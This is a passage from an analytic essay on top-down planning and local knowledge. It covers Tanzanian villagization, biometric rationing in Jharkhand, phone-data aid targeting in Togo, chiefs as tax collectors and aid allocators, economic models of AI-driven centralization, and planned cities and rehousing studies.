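In a 2007 article, *High on Modernity?*, Schneider disputed Scott's explanation. High modernists put their faith in science and careful planning, and Tanzania's campaign had little of either. Officials moved millions of people in about three years, and Makamu also describes a rushed process with unclear goals. Schneider did write of the state's "developmentalist hubris", but leaders can be certain that they know what is good for peasants without any scientific basis.

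Scott's partial answer is that high modernists often care more about whether a village looks modern than whether it works. The officials who demolished Mahambe because its houses were not in line fit that description well. But if both careful planning and its absence count as high modernism, no case could disprove the theory.

Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, objects that Scott treats ujamaa as one more example of a generic state project. Tanzania's leaders idealized the traditional African family and took Maoist China as a model. They also repeatedly told villagers to rely on their own work instead of waiting for the government. In 1970 the ruling party's newspaper warned officials against promising material benefits to attract people to the villages, though better services were among the main reasons for building them. Lal sees a government torn between planning and improvisation,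 which is hard to reconcile with Scott's picture of a state intent on control.

The anthropologist Tania Li argues in *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005) that a theory about the state overlooks many of the people who try to improve whole populations, including scientists, social reformers and charities. Her idea of "improvement" could also cover a company whose AI system reorganized people's lives. She recommends asking what a program did as well as why it failed. Tanzania's villages failed as collective farms, but they gave the government a local administration across the countryside and, if Makamu is right, changed who could own land.

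Herzfeld (2005), in *Political optics and the occlusion of intimate knowledge*, thinks Scott gives too much weight to resistance and too little to the ways officials and local people quietly alter a plan together. The elders of Mahambe managed to do this for a while, but it left their neighbors worse off.

The famous failures Scott describes also have to be compared with programs that worked, such as a planned settlement that Makamu mentions. With British help, Kenya's government bought large European-owned farms in the 1960s and divided them among African smallholders, whose output and cash incomes rose quickly. Officials also organized that program from above, but it gave farmers land they wanted. A fair test of Scott's theory would also have to look for successes under authoritarian governments.

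The four conditions probably explain the size of a failure better than its cause. Tanzania had the same president and much the same vision in 1970 as in 1975. Forced resettlement raised the number of people in villages from about half a million to perhaps ten million or more, which turned an unpopular program into a national upheaval. So few people had volunteered that there is little evidence on whether the plan could have worked for willing settlers.

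### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

Governments can now make people legible without moving them. India sells heavily subsidized grain through licensed shops, and some of it disappears before reaching the families entitled to it, a loss known as leakage. The national identity system, Aadhaar, links a 12-digit number to each person's fingerprints and iris scans. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint check when families collected their rations.

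*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the change with an experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries that randomly selected which areas got the new system first. The fingerprint check did not reduce leakage by itself. It could stop a dealer from claiming grain for a family that did not exist, but not from scanning a real customer's finger and handing over less than the full ration. The check slightly inconvenienced the average family, but families that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less than before.

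In 2017 the state began using the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each dealer, subtracting whatever the dealer should still have had in stock. Leakage then fell sharply. But many dealers no longer had the grain the records showed, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Roughly a fifth to a third of the cut in grain came out of families' rations, and the rest out of leakage. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. The evidence on this later change is weaker than that on the fingerprint check, because the state introduced the later change everywhere at about the same time.

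A poor family's loss of food is more serious than a corrupt dealer's loss of profit, even when both are worth the same amount. A finance ministry might still call the program a success because most of the savings came from reducing corruption.

Biometric checks don't always have this effect. In Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar had earlier found that using biometric smartcards to pay pensions and public-works wages made payments faster and less corrupt without reducing access. Officials there could still pay people who lacked a working card. The two states used similar technology, but Jharkhand's rules put more of the burden of an error on the family.

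The system has since spread to nearly the whole country. Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked* reports the central government's figure that 99.7% of ration cards were linked to Aadhaar. In September 2026 the government announced that it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" cards from October and give holders three months to prove their eligibility through an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). Some of these cards probably belong to people who have died or moved away. Others may belong to families who couldn't get the check to work, and the two groups can look the same in the records.

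### Phone records and cash aid in Togo

When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send money to poor people quickly but had no list of who they were. Its emergency program, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, identifying them by their occupations in the voter register. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers then helped the program use machine learning to choose recipients among the rural poor.

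The researchers first used satellite images to estimate wealth and identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from phone-use records. Anyone in the 100 cantons could apply by phone, and the program paid the applicants whom the model ranked as poorest.

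The budget covered 29% of people in the eligible areas. The model wrongly excluded 53% of the poorest 29%, compared with 59% to 78% under the other methods the government could have used at the time. A full household register would have done better, but Togo did not have one.

Many others never registered, so the model never assessed them. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If each step were independent, about 14 of every 100 poor people in the area would have received money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 0.14). In rural Togo 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did, so the program could be harder for women to enter even if the model treated male and female subscribers alike.

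Unlike a land register, the model used far more detail about each person than any clerk could, but it still reduced that person to one score, and an applicant could not easily tell what had produced it. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10% to 14%, which erased most of the advantage over simply choosing poor areas. Aiken and colleagues also warn that people could game a simpler rule based on phone spending. If people made fewer calls to look poor, the records would change the behavior they were meant to measure, much as Scott's land registers did.

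*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest 21% of households in Bangladesh. A proxy means test, which scores households on surveyed facts such as their size and roof material, found 52% of them. Phone data found 32% and meetings of local residents found 26%, while picking at random would have found 21%. The residents were more likely to choose widows and widowers, so they may have been judging need by something other than spending. Phone data were less accurate than the proxy means test but cost much less to use. Aiken and colleagues estimate that they would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programs, mainly those with small budgets and many households to screen.

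Togo has since gone back to household surveys for its largest program. In December 2025 it launched payments for more than 700,000 vulnerable households, selected with a proxy means test (Togo First, *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households*, 2025). It is also enrolling residents for biometric identity numbers (Togo First, *Togo expands biometric identification drive to Plateaux Region*), partly so that they can claim social benefits. The World Bank is funding this with $72 million.

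Phone records also reveal some kinds of poverty much better than others. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). Predictions of what households owned scored between 0.20 and 0.59. Predictions of whether they had enough to eat scored between 0.04 and 0.17, although Togo had started paying people in 2020 partly because hunger was widespread.

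## Local knowledge, and whether AI can acquire it

Critics of top-down programs often blame their failures on a lack of local knowledge, meaning what people know about their own place, work and neighbors. In Togo, for example, phone records revealed little about who was going hungry, but a neighbor might have known. Local knowledge takes several forms, and some would be much easier for a capable AI system to acquire than others.

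### Four claims about local knowledge

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could gather what it needed, because the facts are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. A trucker knows about a half-empty load, and a shopkeeper knows about spare stock in the back room. Hayek pointed out that statistics leave out much of this, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. He wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot, who could learn what they needed about the rest of the economy from prices.

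The philosopher Michael Polanyi studied tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his best-known line, "We can know more than we can tell." Most of Hayek's examples aren't tacit, since the trucker could describe the half-empty load in one sentence if anyone asked in time.

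Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical skill fitted to a particular place. One of his examples is the harbor pilot, who takes over from a ship's captain near port. The captain may be the better sailor, but the pilot knows the local currents and sandbanks. The pilot could write much of this down, but it would be of little use in another harbor.

Some knowledge does not exist until people act. Nobody can be sure whether a village will support a second bakery until somebody opens one, so no survey can collect that fact in advance.

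A planner who lacks facts scattered among many people needs better reporting, but one who lacks tacit skill needs skilled people or a way to copy what they do. Skill that depends on a place takes time to learn at each new site. Some things can be learned only by trial, such as whether a new bakery will succeed.

### The Groundnut Scheme

Britain's Labour government launched a scheme to grow groundnuts (peanuts) in Tanganyika in 1947, hoping to relieve a world shortage of fats and help both economies, according to History Today's *Britain Abandons the Groundnuts Scheme*. The officials who chose the sites spent only nine weeks in the field, according to San José State University. They wanted red, sandy soil in areas with few inhabitants. At Kongwa, in central Tanganyika, they found Africans growing groundnuts successfully on small plots and reported favorably on the area, although almost no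 rainfall data existed for it.

Time's *Groundnuts on the Rocks* compared the original estimates with what the government corporation in charge later reported:

| | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 3,210,000 acres cleared by 1952 | 49,620 acres planted |
| Groundnuts | 277,676 tons in 1949 alone | 2,150 tons |
| Time to clear an acre | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Cost | About £24 million for the whole scheme | About £23 million already spent |

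By the time Britain gave up, the scheme had cost £36 million, more than £1 billion in today's money, and had exported almost no groundnuts, according to Westcott's history of it.

Kongwa had enough rain for a groundnut crop in only one year between 1947 and 1951, according to the Museum of English Rural Life. When the soil dried out, it became as hard as a tennis court. Tractors and bulldozers from army-surplus stores in Egypt were inadequate for the work, the Environment & Society Portal notes. A mechanized farm also needs roads, fuel and repair shops, which the Royal African Society's *Developing African agriculture* describes as lacking and enormously expensive to provide.

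The planners could have learned some of this by asking the farmers of Kongwa, who probably knew how often the rains failed and what the ground was like in the dry season. But the farmers could not have said how long a bulldozer would take to clear an acre, because nobody had tried it there. The MERL gives the lack of a pilot test as the main reason for the failure. A trial on a few hundred acres would have cost a small fraction of what the scheme did, and would have exposed the slow clearing, the hard soil and probably the poor rainfall.

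The farmers' success may even have misled the planners. A family growing groundnuts by hand can pick its best patch of ground and fall back on other crops in a dry year, so its harvest is weak evidence of what thousands of acres farmed with tractors would yield.

An AI system planning the same farm today could check satellite rainfall estimates and soil maps, and it would probably reject Kongwa quickly. Those records did not exist in 1947, so a more intelligent planner would have had little more information. It might have insisted on a trial, but seeing the need for one did not take unusual intelligence. The planners knew they had almost no rainfall data, but they were in a hurry, and the scheme's director described the project as a "war" with nature.

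### What Congolese chiefs knew about their neighbors

The Groundnut Scheme shows that ignorance can be expensive, but not how much local knowledge is worth. An experiment in Kananga, a Congolese city of nearly a million people, came closer to measuring that. In 2018 the provincial government randomly assigned state agents to collect a property tax in some neighborhoods and city chiefs to collect it in others. The tax was about $2 a year for most households and $9 for those with sturdier houses. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

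The chiefs are long-standing residents who settle disputes, organize communal work and receive no regular salary. They followed the same rules as the state agents, and both groups earned a share of what they collected. In the chiefs' neighborhoods, 9.5% of properties paid, compared with 6.3% in the agents', according to the working paper by Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2020). The chiefs brought in 44% more revenue.

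The chiefs collected more than the agents only after property registration, when collectors could choose which homes to revisit. During registration, every collector had to go from house to house in order, and the chiefs collected no more than the agents. The chiefs' later advantage did not come from visiting more homes, so they seem to have been better at choosing whom to ask, rather than at persuading people to pay. When researchers showed both groups photographs of property owners and asked for their names, jobs and schooling, the chiefs scored 73% higher.

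The experiment also tested whether the chiefs could pass this knowledge on. In another set of neighborhoods, state agents collected the tax after spending half a day with the chief, who went through the register and rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay. Compliance was 2.4 percentage points higher there than where agents had no such help. The advantage was 3.2 points where chiefs collected the tax themselves, so agents gained very roughly three-quarters of it from a single meeting.

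Balán and colleagues, citing Polanyi, think the rest was probably knowledge the chiefs could not put into words. But one of their main examples is knowing when a household has cash. A chief could say that in one sentence, but it might be out of date a week later. If so, an agent who phoned the chief every morning might have closed more of the gap. The chiefs may also have kept some information to themselves. The researchers doubt this, because the households the chiefs recommended closely resembled those chiefs visited when they collected the tax themselves.

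Chiefs were about 2 percentage points more likely than state agents to take bribes, which people mostly paid instead of the tax. But chiefs exempted elderly and disabled owners more accurately, and trust in the government did not fall. Collection by chiefs was 53% more cost-effective, according to the American Economic Association's *Building state capacity with local elites* (2022). A government would prefer state agents only if it considered a dollar of bribes 15 times as bad as a dollar of extra revenue was good.

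All the extra payments came from owners of the cheaper houses. The researchers found no sign that households were worse off when chiefs collected the tax than when agents did, but the chiefs' knowledge helped the tax office more obviously than it helped their neighbors. An AI system with the same knowledge could likewise use it to take more from people.

### How Malawian chiefs handed out subsidies

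*Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) followed 1,559 households in 61 Malawian villages from 2011 to 2013. Village chiefs, most of whom had inherited the position, largely decided who received subsidized fertilizer and seed and, after a drought, food aid. The government intended both for the poor but set no precise rule for choosing recipients.

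Basurto and colleagues compared the chiefs' choices with a random draw and with those of a proxy means test, the kind of scoring formula that did best in Bangladesh. They judged need by each household's spending per person on non-staple food. The table shows the share of all households that each method wrongly left out in 2012.

| Method | Fertilizer and seed | Food aid |
|---|---|---|
| Chiefs | 14.4% | 15.1% |
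| Formula | 10.9% | 13.7% |
| Random draw | 12.9% | 16.2% |

By this measure, the chiefs were worse than the formula at allocating fertilizer and seed, and no better than chance. Their mistakes mostly involved households near the cutoff, so they did less harm than random mistakes would have. For food aid, the gap between the chiefs and the formula was small enough to be due to chance.

But the chiefs seem to have considered more than poverty. They gave more fertilizer and seed to farmers who expected to gain more from fertilizer, which the formula would not have done. They did this mainly in villages where households often shared, so that one farmer's good harvest could feed several families. They also favored people who had recently lost crops or animals or been through a drought or flood. An official who saw only the poverty scores would have counted some of these sensible choices as errors.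 The evidence on harvests is weaker than the rest because it comes from interviews with about 530 households in 2014, after the subsidies had gone out.

The chiefs also favored their relatives, who were 11 percentage points more likely to get food aid than other villagers in similar circumstances. This had little effect on how well the aid reached the poor, because the relatives were about as poor as everyone else. The same favoritism would do more harm where the chief's family was rich.

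### When central control would produce more

In Kananga, a half-day meeting was enough to give the state much of the chiefs' knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can transfer such knowledge cheaply and almost completely. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. All three must put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat. How hard they try depends on what they expect to earn from it, which depends partly on who owns the cafés.

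To divide the earnings, the model imagines the three joining the business in a random order, with each of them receiving whatever they add on arrival. Economists call the average over all the orders the Shapley value. There are six possible orders:

- In three of them, a given manager arrives before headquarters and can earn only what she could produce alone.
- In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager.
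- In two, she arrives last. All the cafés are already in the business by then, so it makes no difference who owns them.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only hers. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value she could get without headquarters, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

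Suppose a little extra effort by a manager is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If she owns the café, she gets an average of 1/6 + 3α/6 from the orders in which ownership matters. If headquarters owns both cafés, her extra effort is worth nothing when she works alone and λ when she works with headquarters, so she gets λ/6. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to try when λ > 1 + 3α. Owning both cafés never reduces headquarters' own reason to try, so above this threshold central ownership must produce more in total.

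When autonomy is 0.2, the threshold is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the multiplier is 1.8, extra effort earns the manager 0.30 under central ownership and about 0.27 under local ownership. If the multiplier is 1.4, she earns only 0.23 under central ownership. Central ownership could then still produce more overall, but only if headquarters' own effort mattered enough.

This calculation assumes that a manager's knowledge can move to headquarters along with her café. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café whose manager is absent, because nobody else knows how to run it. The multiplier then no longer affects the comparison, and the manager gets 1/6 under central ownership compared with 1/6 + 3α/6 under local ownership. Local ownership produces more whenever she can achieve anything on her own, which is Hayek's conclusion.

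AI could also let headquarters manage more sites. In a version with 21 similar cafés and an autonomy of 0.2, the threshold is 3.66 if headquarters can process information about only seven of them and 1.22 if it can process information about all 21.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that very capable AI would lead to much more centralization. As early signs, they cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each store when to mix dough, and Walmart, which moved decisions about stock from store managers to its head office. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. But firms can grow for many reasons, and customers who dislike a firm can buy from another.

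The model is harder to apply to a modernization program. Its three parties agree at the start on who will own what, but Tanzanian farmers had no such say about their villages. The model also adds up everyone's gains, so central control can produce the higher total even if some people lose badly. And nobody has measured λ or α for a village. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that knowledge can also move from the center to local people. An AI system that gave every farmer the expertise of a government agronomist would make local control work better.

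### What AI can learn

AI has weakened Hayek's argument most where somebody already records the facts. A head office with live sales data can know more about a store's customers than the store's manager does. An AI system could also talk to every household in a district in its own language, which no colonial officer could do. But people may not tell it the truth. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists truthful reporting among the problems that AI planning would still face. If Malawi's government had promised fertilizer to whoever expected the largest gains, every farmer would have had a reason to exaggerate. A chief who has watched the same fields for 20 years is harder to fool. Satellite images of past harvests would help an AI system check farmers' claims, but they could not show who has a sick child or a debt.

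Tacit knowledge now looks like less of an obstacle for AI. Polanyi may have been right that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but self-driving cars learned from huge numbers of examples, without anyone having to put the skill into words.

Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a narrow physical task, and contrasts it with the work of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while a client asks for more time to repay a loan. A system trained on recordings of such meetings would depend on what somebody had chosen to record, and Cosmos Institute argues that more computing power cannot solve this problem. That seems too strong, because the bank manager also notices only part of what happens, and a bank could compare her record of spotting bad loans with an AI system's. The essay's point about her stake in the outcome is more convincing. She lives in the community,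 and her reputation suffers if she is wrong.

Skills specific to one place are harder to learn because there are few examples. There are millions of hours of driving video, but a valley with unusual soil may have no written harvest records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machine learning has handled common patterns better than rare ones, though they expect this weakness to shrink. A more capable system would still need some examples, though fewer. It could gather them by placing sensors in the fields, asking residents and observing several seasons. Most of this depends more on time than on intelligence, and a system with broad powers might act before it had finished.

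*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, proposes leaving local knowledge where it is and letting local people shape many AI systems. The company accepts that AI can advance without human help in mathematics, where models now solve long-standing problems on their own, because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. But the staff of a kitchen or a shop are always revising both what they do and what they are aiming for, so Thinking Machines wants organizations to train models on their own knowledge and keep updating them.

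The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It builds tools for customizing models and acknowledges that it benefits when customers make the most of their unique advantages. It may still be right, but it offers no measurements showing that locally trained models work better. "Local" can also mean different people. The model's owner might be a plantation company whose workers have no say in how the model is trained. A model trained on a Malawian chief's decisions would learn which farmers use fertilizer well, but it would probably also learn to favor the chief's relatives.

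The hardest knowledge to get in advance is the kind people gain only by acting. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People learned they wanted one only after they could buy it, so more data about their earlier preferences would not have helped.

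Somebody had to try selling the Walkman, but an AI system could have done that by making a few thousand players and seeing who bought them. Good predictions would also let it skip many trials that were bound to fail. But a single central system may not try ideas it considers bad. Morita could go ahead against the advice of his own company, and in a market an outsider with some money can also try an idea that others reject. To match this, a central system would have to support some projects it expected to fail.

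Trials are also much easier to justify when people can ignore them. Shoppers who did not want a Walkman could choose not to buy one, but a family cannot opt out when a planner moves its village as an experiment.

### How relying on AI could erode local knowledge

AI may also change how much people bother to learn. In the café model, a manager who loses her café has less reason to study her neighborhood's tastes, unless central coordination makes her effort valuable enough to compensate. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarizes a model of a broader version of this problem by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar.

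In this model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and facts about one's own situation, and people usually learn the two together. A farmer who works out why her maize is dying also learns something about maize disease that can help her neighbors. If an AI system simply tells her what to do, she has less reason to investigate, and her neighbors learn nothing from her. Each person loses little by relying on the advice, but the shared stock of knowledge shrinks unless people keep adding to it. If it falls below a certain level, learning becomes less worthwhile for everyone, and the stock can keep shrinking until it is gone. By then, even accurate personal advice is useless because people no longer understand enough to apply it.

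In this model, AI can leave people better off if it is moderately accurate but worse off if it is very accurate. The summary cites declining activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as suggestive evidence. But fewer posts do not show that people know less, because programmers who ask an AI system instead may be learning just as much. The model's pessimistic result also depends on the assumption that AI adds little knowledge of its own, which looks doubtful in mathematics but more plausible for knowledge of the soil in one valley.

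Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's analysis supports a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A cap would mean deliberately giving a farmer a worse diagnosis of this year's blight so that people keep learning to recognize blight themselves. That would be hard to defend to a family that lost its crop. In their model, making it easier for people to share what they learn also lowers the risk that public knowledge will collapse, and it leaves people better off without making anyone's advice worse.

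## Planned cities and rehousing: how much to fix in advance

A planner who can't learn everything about a place beforehand can leave some decisions to its future residents. Room for revision is how much of the plan residents can change. They may have a legal right to change it, as when a family adds a room to a house it owns, or they may change it without that right because nobody stops them.

A city can have a plan and still leave room for revision. Suppose it marks out streets and plots on an empty field, then lets each owner build a house, a workshop or a shop. The owners can't move the streets, but they can decide most other things. Without any plan, the first families would settle wherever they liked, and fire engines might not be able to reach the families who came later.

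Planners can also keep all the flexibility for themselves. Officials can redesign a district every year without giving residents any more say than before. Freedom to leave is also different from the power to change a place, since a tenant who can move out may still be unable to alter anything about the apartment.

### What Brasília's planners tried to abolish

Brasília, one of the purest examples of high modernism, was built in less than four years and became Brazil's capital in April 1960. Lucio Costa drew the master plan and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings. Both were followers of the architect Le Corbusier, who wanted cities to separate housing, work, recreation and traffic.

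The planners hoped the new city would weaken Brazil's class divisions. They gave the apartment blocks in each residential unit the same height and façade, and meant to assign the larger apartments to families with more dependents, whatever their rank. The anthropologist James Holston (1989), in *Premises and Paradoxes*, quotes a report in which the state company that built the city stated as fact that the design forced residents to live like "one big family".

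Costa also tried to abolish the street. He replaced intersections with traffic circles and highway ramps, and turned the shops toward the gardens of the apartment blocks, with a service road behind them for deliveries. Holston points out in *The Modernist City* that the Portuguese word for "street" does not appear in Costa's plan. But Brazilians used street corners to meet friends and hear the news. An engineer from the city of Fortaleza told Holston that to see a friend in Brasília, he practically had to go to the friend's house.

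### How residents and workers changed the city

The first residents ignored the shops' garden entrances and used the delivery side as the front, because the sidewalk and the traffic were there. The change was cheap, and it gave part of the city something like an ordinary shopping street.

That happened in the South Wing, the half of the residential area that the government built first. The planners learned from it what residents wanted, and they designed the North Wing to make it harder to get. They set the shops there about 25 feet back from the curb and several feet above it, so customers had to climb stairs to reach them. Later they approved an inward-facing mall with blank outer walls, which one administrator described as "the way all of Brasilia was supposed to have been built".

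Wealthier residents could change more. Many senior officials left the apartment blocks for private houses across the lake, and joined exclusive clubs instead of setting up the shared ones in Costa's plan. These choices made the city less equal, so anyone who sympathizes with the planners' aims has reason to regret some of the revisions. But residents told Holston that housing people with very different ways of life in the same block caused fights between neighbors.

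The plan made less provision for the people who built Brasília. About 40,000 people lived around the site during the first phase of construction, according to Places Journal's *Brasília and the Populist Frontier*. Many contract laborers put up their own houses in a boomtown called Cidade Livre, or "free city", and poorer migrants built dozens of smaller camps. Costa and Niemeyer expected workers to move into the finished city, after which the authorities could clear the camps. The government razed nearly all of the informal camps, and some now lie under the city's artificial lake. But the residents of Cidade Livre organized against eviction and stayed.

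By the 1980s, almost three-quarters of the Federal District's people lived in satellite cities outside the planned center. Squatters founded some of these cities, and the government laid out others. The center depended on the satellite cities for labor, including the servants who came with senior officials' jobs. According to Brayner (2025), residents of Ceilândia, one of the largest, shaped much of it themselves.

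Officials responded to squatters and organized opposition by denying people political rights, repressing their associations and restricting who could get housing. Holston argues in *Spaces of Insurgent Citizenship* that these efforts to save the plan recreated the unequal Brazil it was meant to replace. The surviving camps, which began as improvised neighborhoods, are now part of the official city, but heritage rules confine them to their original area, according to Places Journal.

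### The case for Brasília

Brasília also gave many people a better life than they could have had elsewhere. Holston compares Ceilândia, then the poorest satellite city, with the poorest outlying area of São Paulo in the late 1970s and early 1980s:

| Service | Ceilândia | São Paulo's poorest outskirts |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with sewers | 60% | 19% |
| Homes with telephones | 11% | 5% |
| Homes with trash collection | 100% | 80% |
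| Streets with public lighting | 74% | 25% |

People in the center of Brasília missed the crowds of their hometowns, but they praised the center's calm, low crime and reliable services, and many came to think the trade worthwhile. Holston's survey of several ministries found that most senior appointees who lost their posts took another government job in Brasília, although they had better chances than other bureaucrats of finding work elsewhere.

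Comparing Brasília with São Paulo doesn't isolate the plan's effect, because Brasília also had the money and attention that governments give a national showcase. Even if the plan deserves some credit, its parts were separable. Ceilândia's sewers, for example, would have worked just as well if every shop in the center had faced the road.

### Better houses in the wrong place

In 1987 the Self Employed Women's Association, an Indian union for poor women, held a lottery for subsidized houses in Ahmedabad. All 497 entrants rolled cigarettes for a living, mostly at home in central slums, and 110 won. A union leader drew the names from a bowl, so the lottery amounted to a randomized trial. For *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?* (2016), Barnhardt, Field and Pande tracked down 443 of the women or their families in 2007, 14 years after the winners received their houses.

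The houses were better than slum housing, and the rent was less than half of what lottery losers paid on average. But the houses were 7.5 miles from the city center. Of the winners, 34% never moved in and another 32% moved in but later left. On average, winners and losers had similar incomes and health, and their children had spent a similar amount of time in school.

Of the winners who left and gave a reason, 76% named some form of isolation. One woman's husband had cycled an hour each way to his old job and sometimes fell ill from exhaustion. After an earthquake, riots and an epidemic hit the city, losers reported a little help from friends and relatives, while winners reported none. Of the losers, 93% knew someone with whom they could exchange small loans of money or food, compared with roughly 84% of the winners. The move may not explain this gap, because about 94% of the winners still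 living in the new houses had someone to exchange loans with, compared with 72% of the winners who never moved in.

The new neighborhood had some social advantages. About 38% of winners had recently worked with neighbors on a shared problem, such as gutters or road repairs, twice the share among losers. Barnhardt and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to rule out modest benefits to winners' incomes or health.

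The women had asked for housing, and when they entered the lottery they knew everything about it except the location. Six years passed between the draw and construction, which left plenty of time to ask the winners about the site. The organizers had great trouble finding land, so they may have had no better site to offer. But they could still have asked the winners whether they would prefer improvements to their existing homes.

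The contract also left families little room to adapt. They could become owners after 20 years only if all 110 winners stayed and paid their rent every month. Even if each family independently had a 99% chance of meeting these terms, the chance that all 110 would was only 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. Nobody received a title. The rules also banned subletting, though by 2007 a third of the winners had illegally sold their houses. Buyers got no legal right to stay, so sellers couldn't recover the full value. Legal resale would have helped these families, but it might also have let better-off people buy up the subsidized houses.

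### Chile's displaced children

Ahmedabad's winners could go back to the slums they had left. Families in Chile had less chance of returning because their government was clearing the slums. Between 1979 and 1984, it moved two-thirds of the families in its program to housing projects on the edges of cities and rehoused the other third on their original sites.

*Sent Away* (Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera, 2026) compared the children of the two groups 40 years later. The displaced children had completed 0.62 fewer years of school and earned 10.2% less. They were also more likely to work informally and to live in poor areas. Since both groups had received housing, a new house alone can't explain the gap. *Sent Away* attributes it to moving children to places with fewer opportunities and breaking up their families' social networks.

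Officials did not use a lottery to choose which slums to move, so the comparison would overstate the damage if they tended to choose slums whose children already had the worst prospects. But the explanation closely resembles what people said in Ahmedabad, where a lottery decided who was offered a house. The studies' findings on schooling and income differ, perhaps because the Ahmedabad families who would have lost most could refuse the house or leave it. Barnhardt and colleagues think this is why they found no harm to winners' children on average.

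A second study of Chile, *In-situ Upgrading or Population Relocation?*, followed slums across the country for more than 20 years. Its results also favor rebuilding in place, which brought lasting improvements in housing.

### Streets first, houses later

In the 1970s, while Tanzania's government was forcing rural families into standard villages, its "sites and services" projects in cities laid out plots and basic infrastructure on empty land but left people to build their own houses. In *Planning ahead for better neighborhoods*, Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2021) studied such projects from the 1970s and 1980s in seven cities.

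The researchers used a spatial regression discontinuity design, which compares places just inside a project's boundary with places just outside it. Both sides were empty at the start, and land a short walk apart is usually similar, so the project probably caused any sudden change in housing at the boundary. This reasoning fails if officials drew the boundary where the land changed, for example along the edge of a swamp.

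By the 2010s the project areas had larger, more orderly buildings than the neighboring land, and more of those buildings had water and electricity, according to the 2017 version of the study, *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*. The project areas had also attracted somewhat better-educated residents, but the difference was too small to account for the better housing. A neighborhood can improve without helping the poorest families, who may not be able to afford a plot there.

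About half of the projects instead upgraded existing squatter settlements. Decades later these areas looked, if anything, worse than neighboring land that had received no services. This is weak evidence against upgrading, because the settlements were already crowded when the work began and might have become worse without it. But it fits the fact that roads are harder to add to a crowded settlement than to an empty field, because builders have to demolish houses to make room.

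Rebuilding slums in place did well in the Chilean studies, but they compared it with moving residents elsewhere. The Tanzanian study compared upgrading with preparing land before anyone settled there, so the results need not conflict. Where a slum already exists, a government can no longer prepare the land first, but it can still do so for families who have yet to move to the city.

### What to fix and what to leave open

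None of these studies isolated the effect of leaving room for revision. In Tanzania people built their own houses on both sides of the boundary, so the study measures the value of streets, plots and services, not the value of letting residents build the houses. Measuring that would require a third area where the state built the houses too. The evidence against fixing too much comes mainly from Brasília's shops and from Ahmedabad's abandoned houses, where the main complaint was about the site.

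Together, though, the cases support a rough rule. Planners should fix the things that many people share and that would be expensive to move later, such as street lines and plot boundaries. They should leave open whatever a household can change at its own expense without much harm to the neighbors, such as the layout of a kitchen. They should take the most care in choosing the site, because a family can't later move its house closer to work.

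This rule is hard to apply to sewers. Most rely on gravity, so the pipes must slope steadily downhill, and they must be wide enough for houses that haven't been built yet. One family's waste can also poison the next family's water, which gives the state a non-paternalistic reason to intervene. According to Holston, landlords and defenders of citizens' rights blocked housing regulation in London and Paris until the cholera epidemics of the 1840s. Governments then gained powers to inspect homes and, eventually, to take land.

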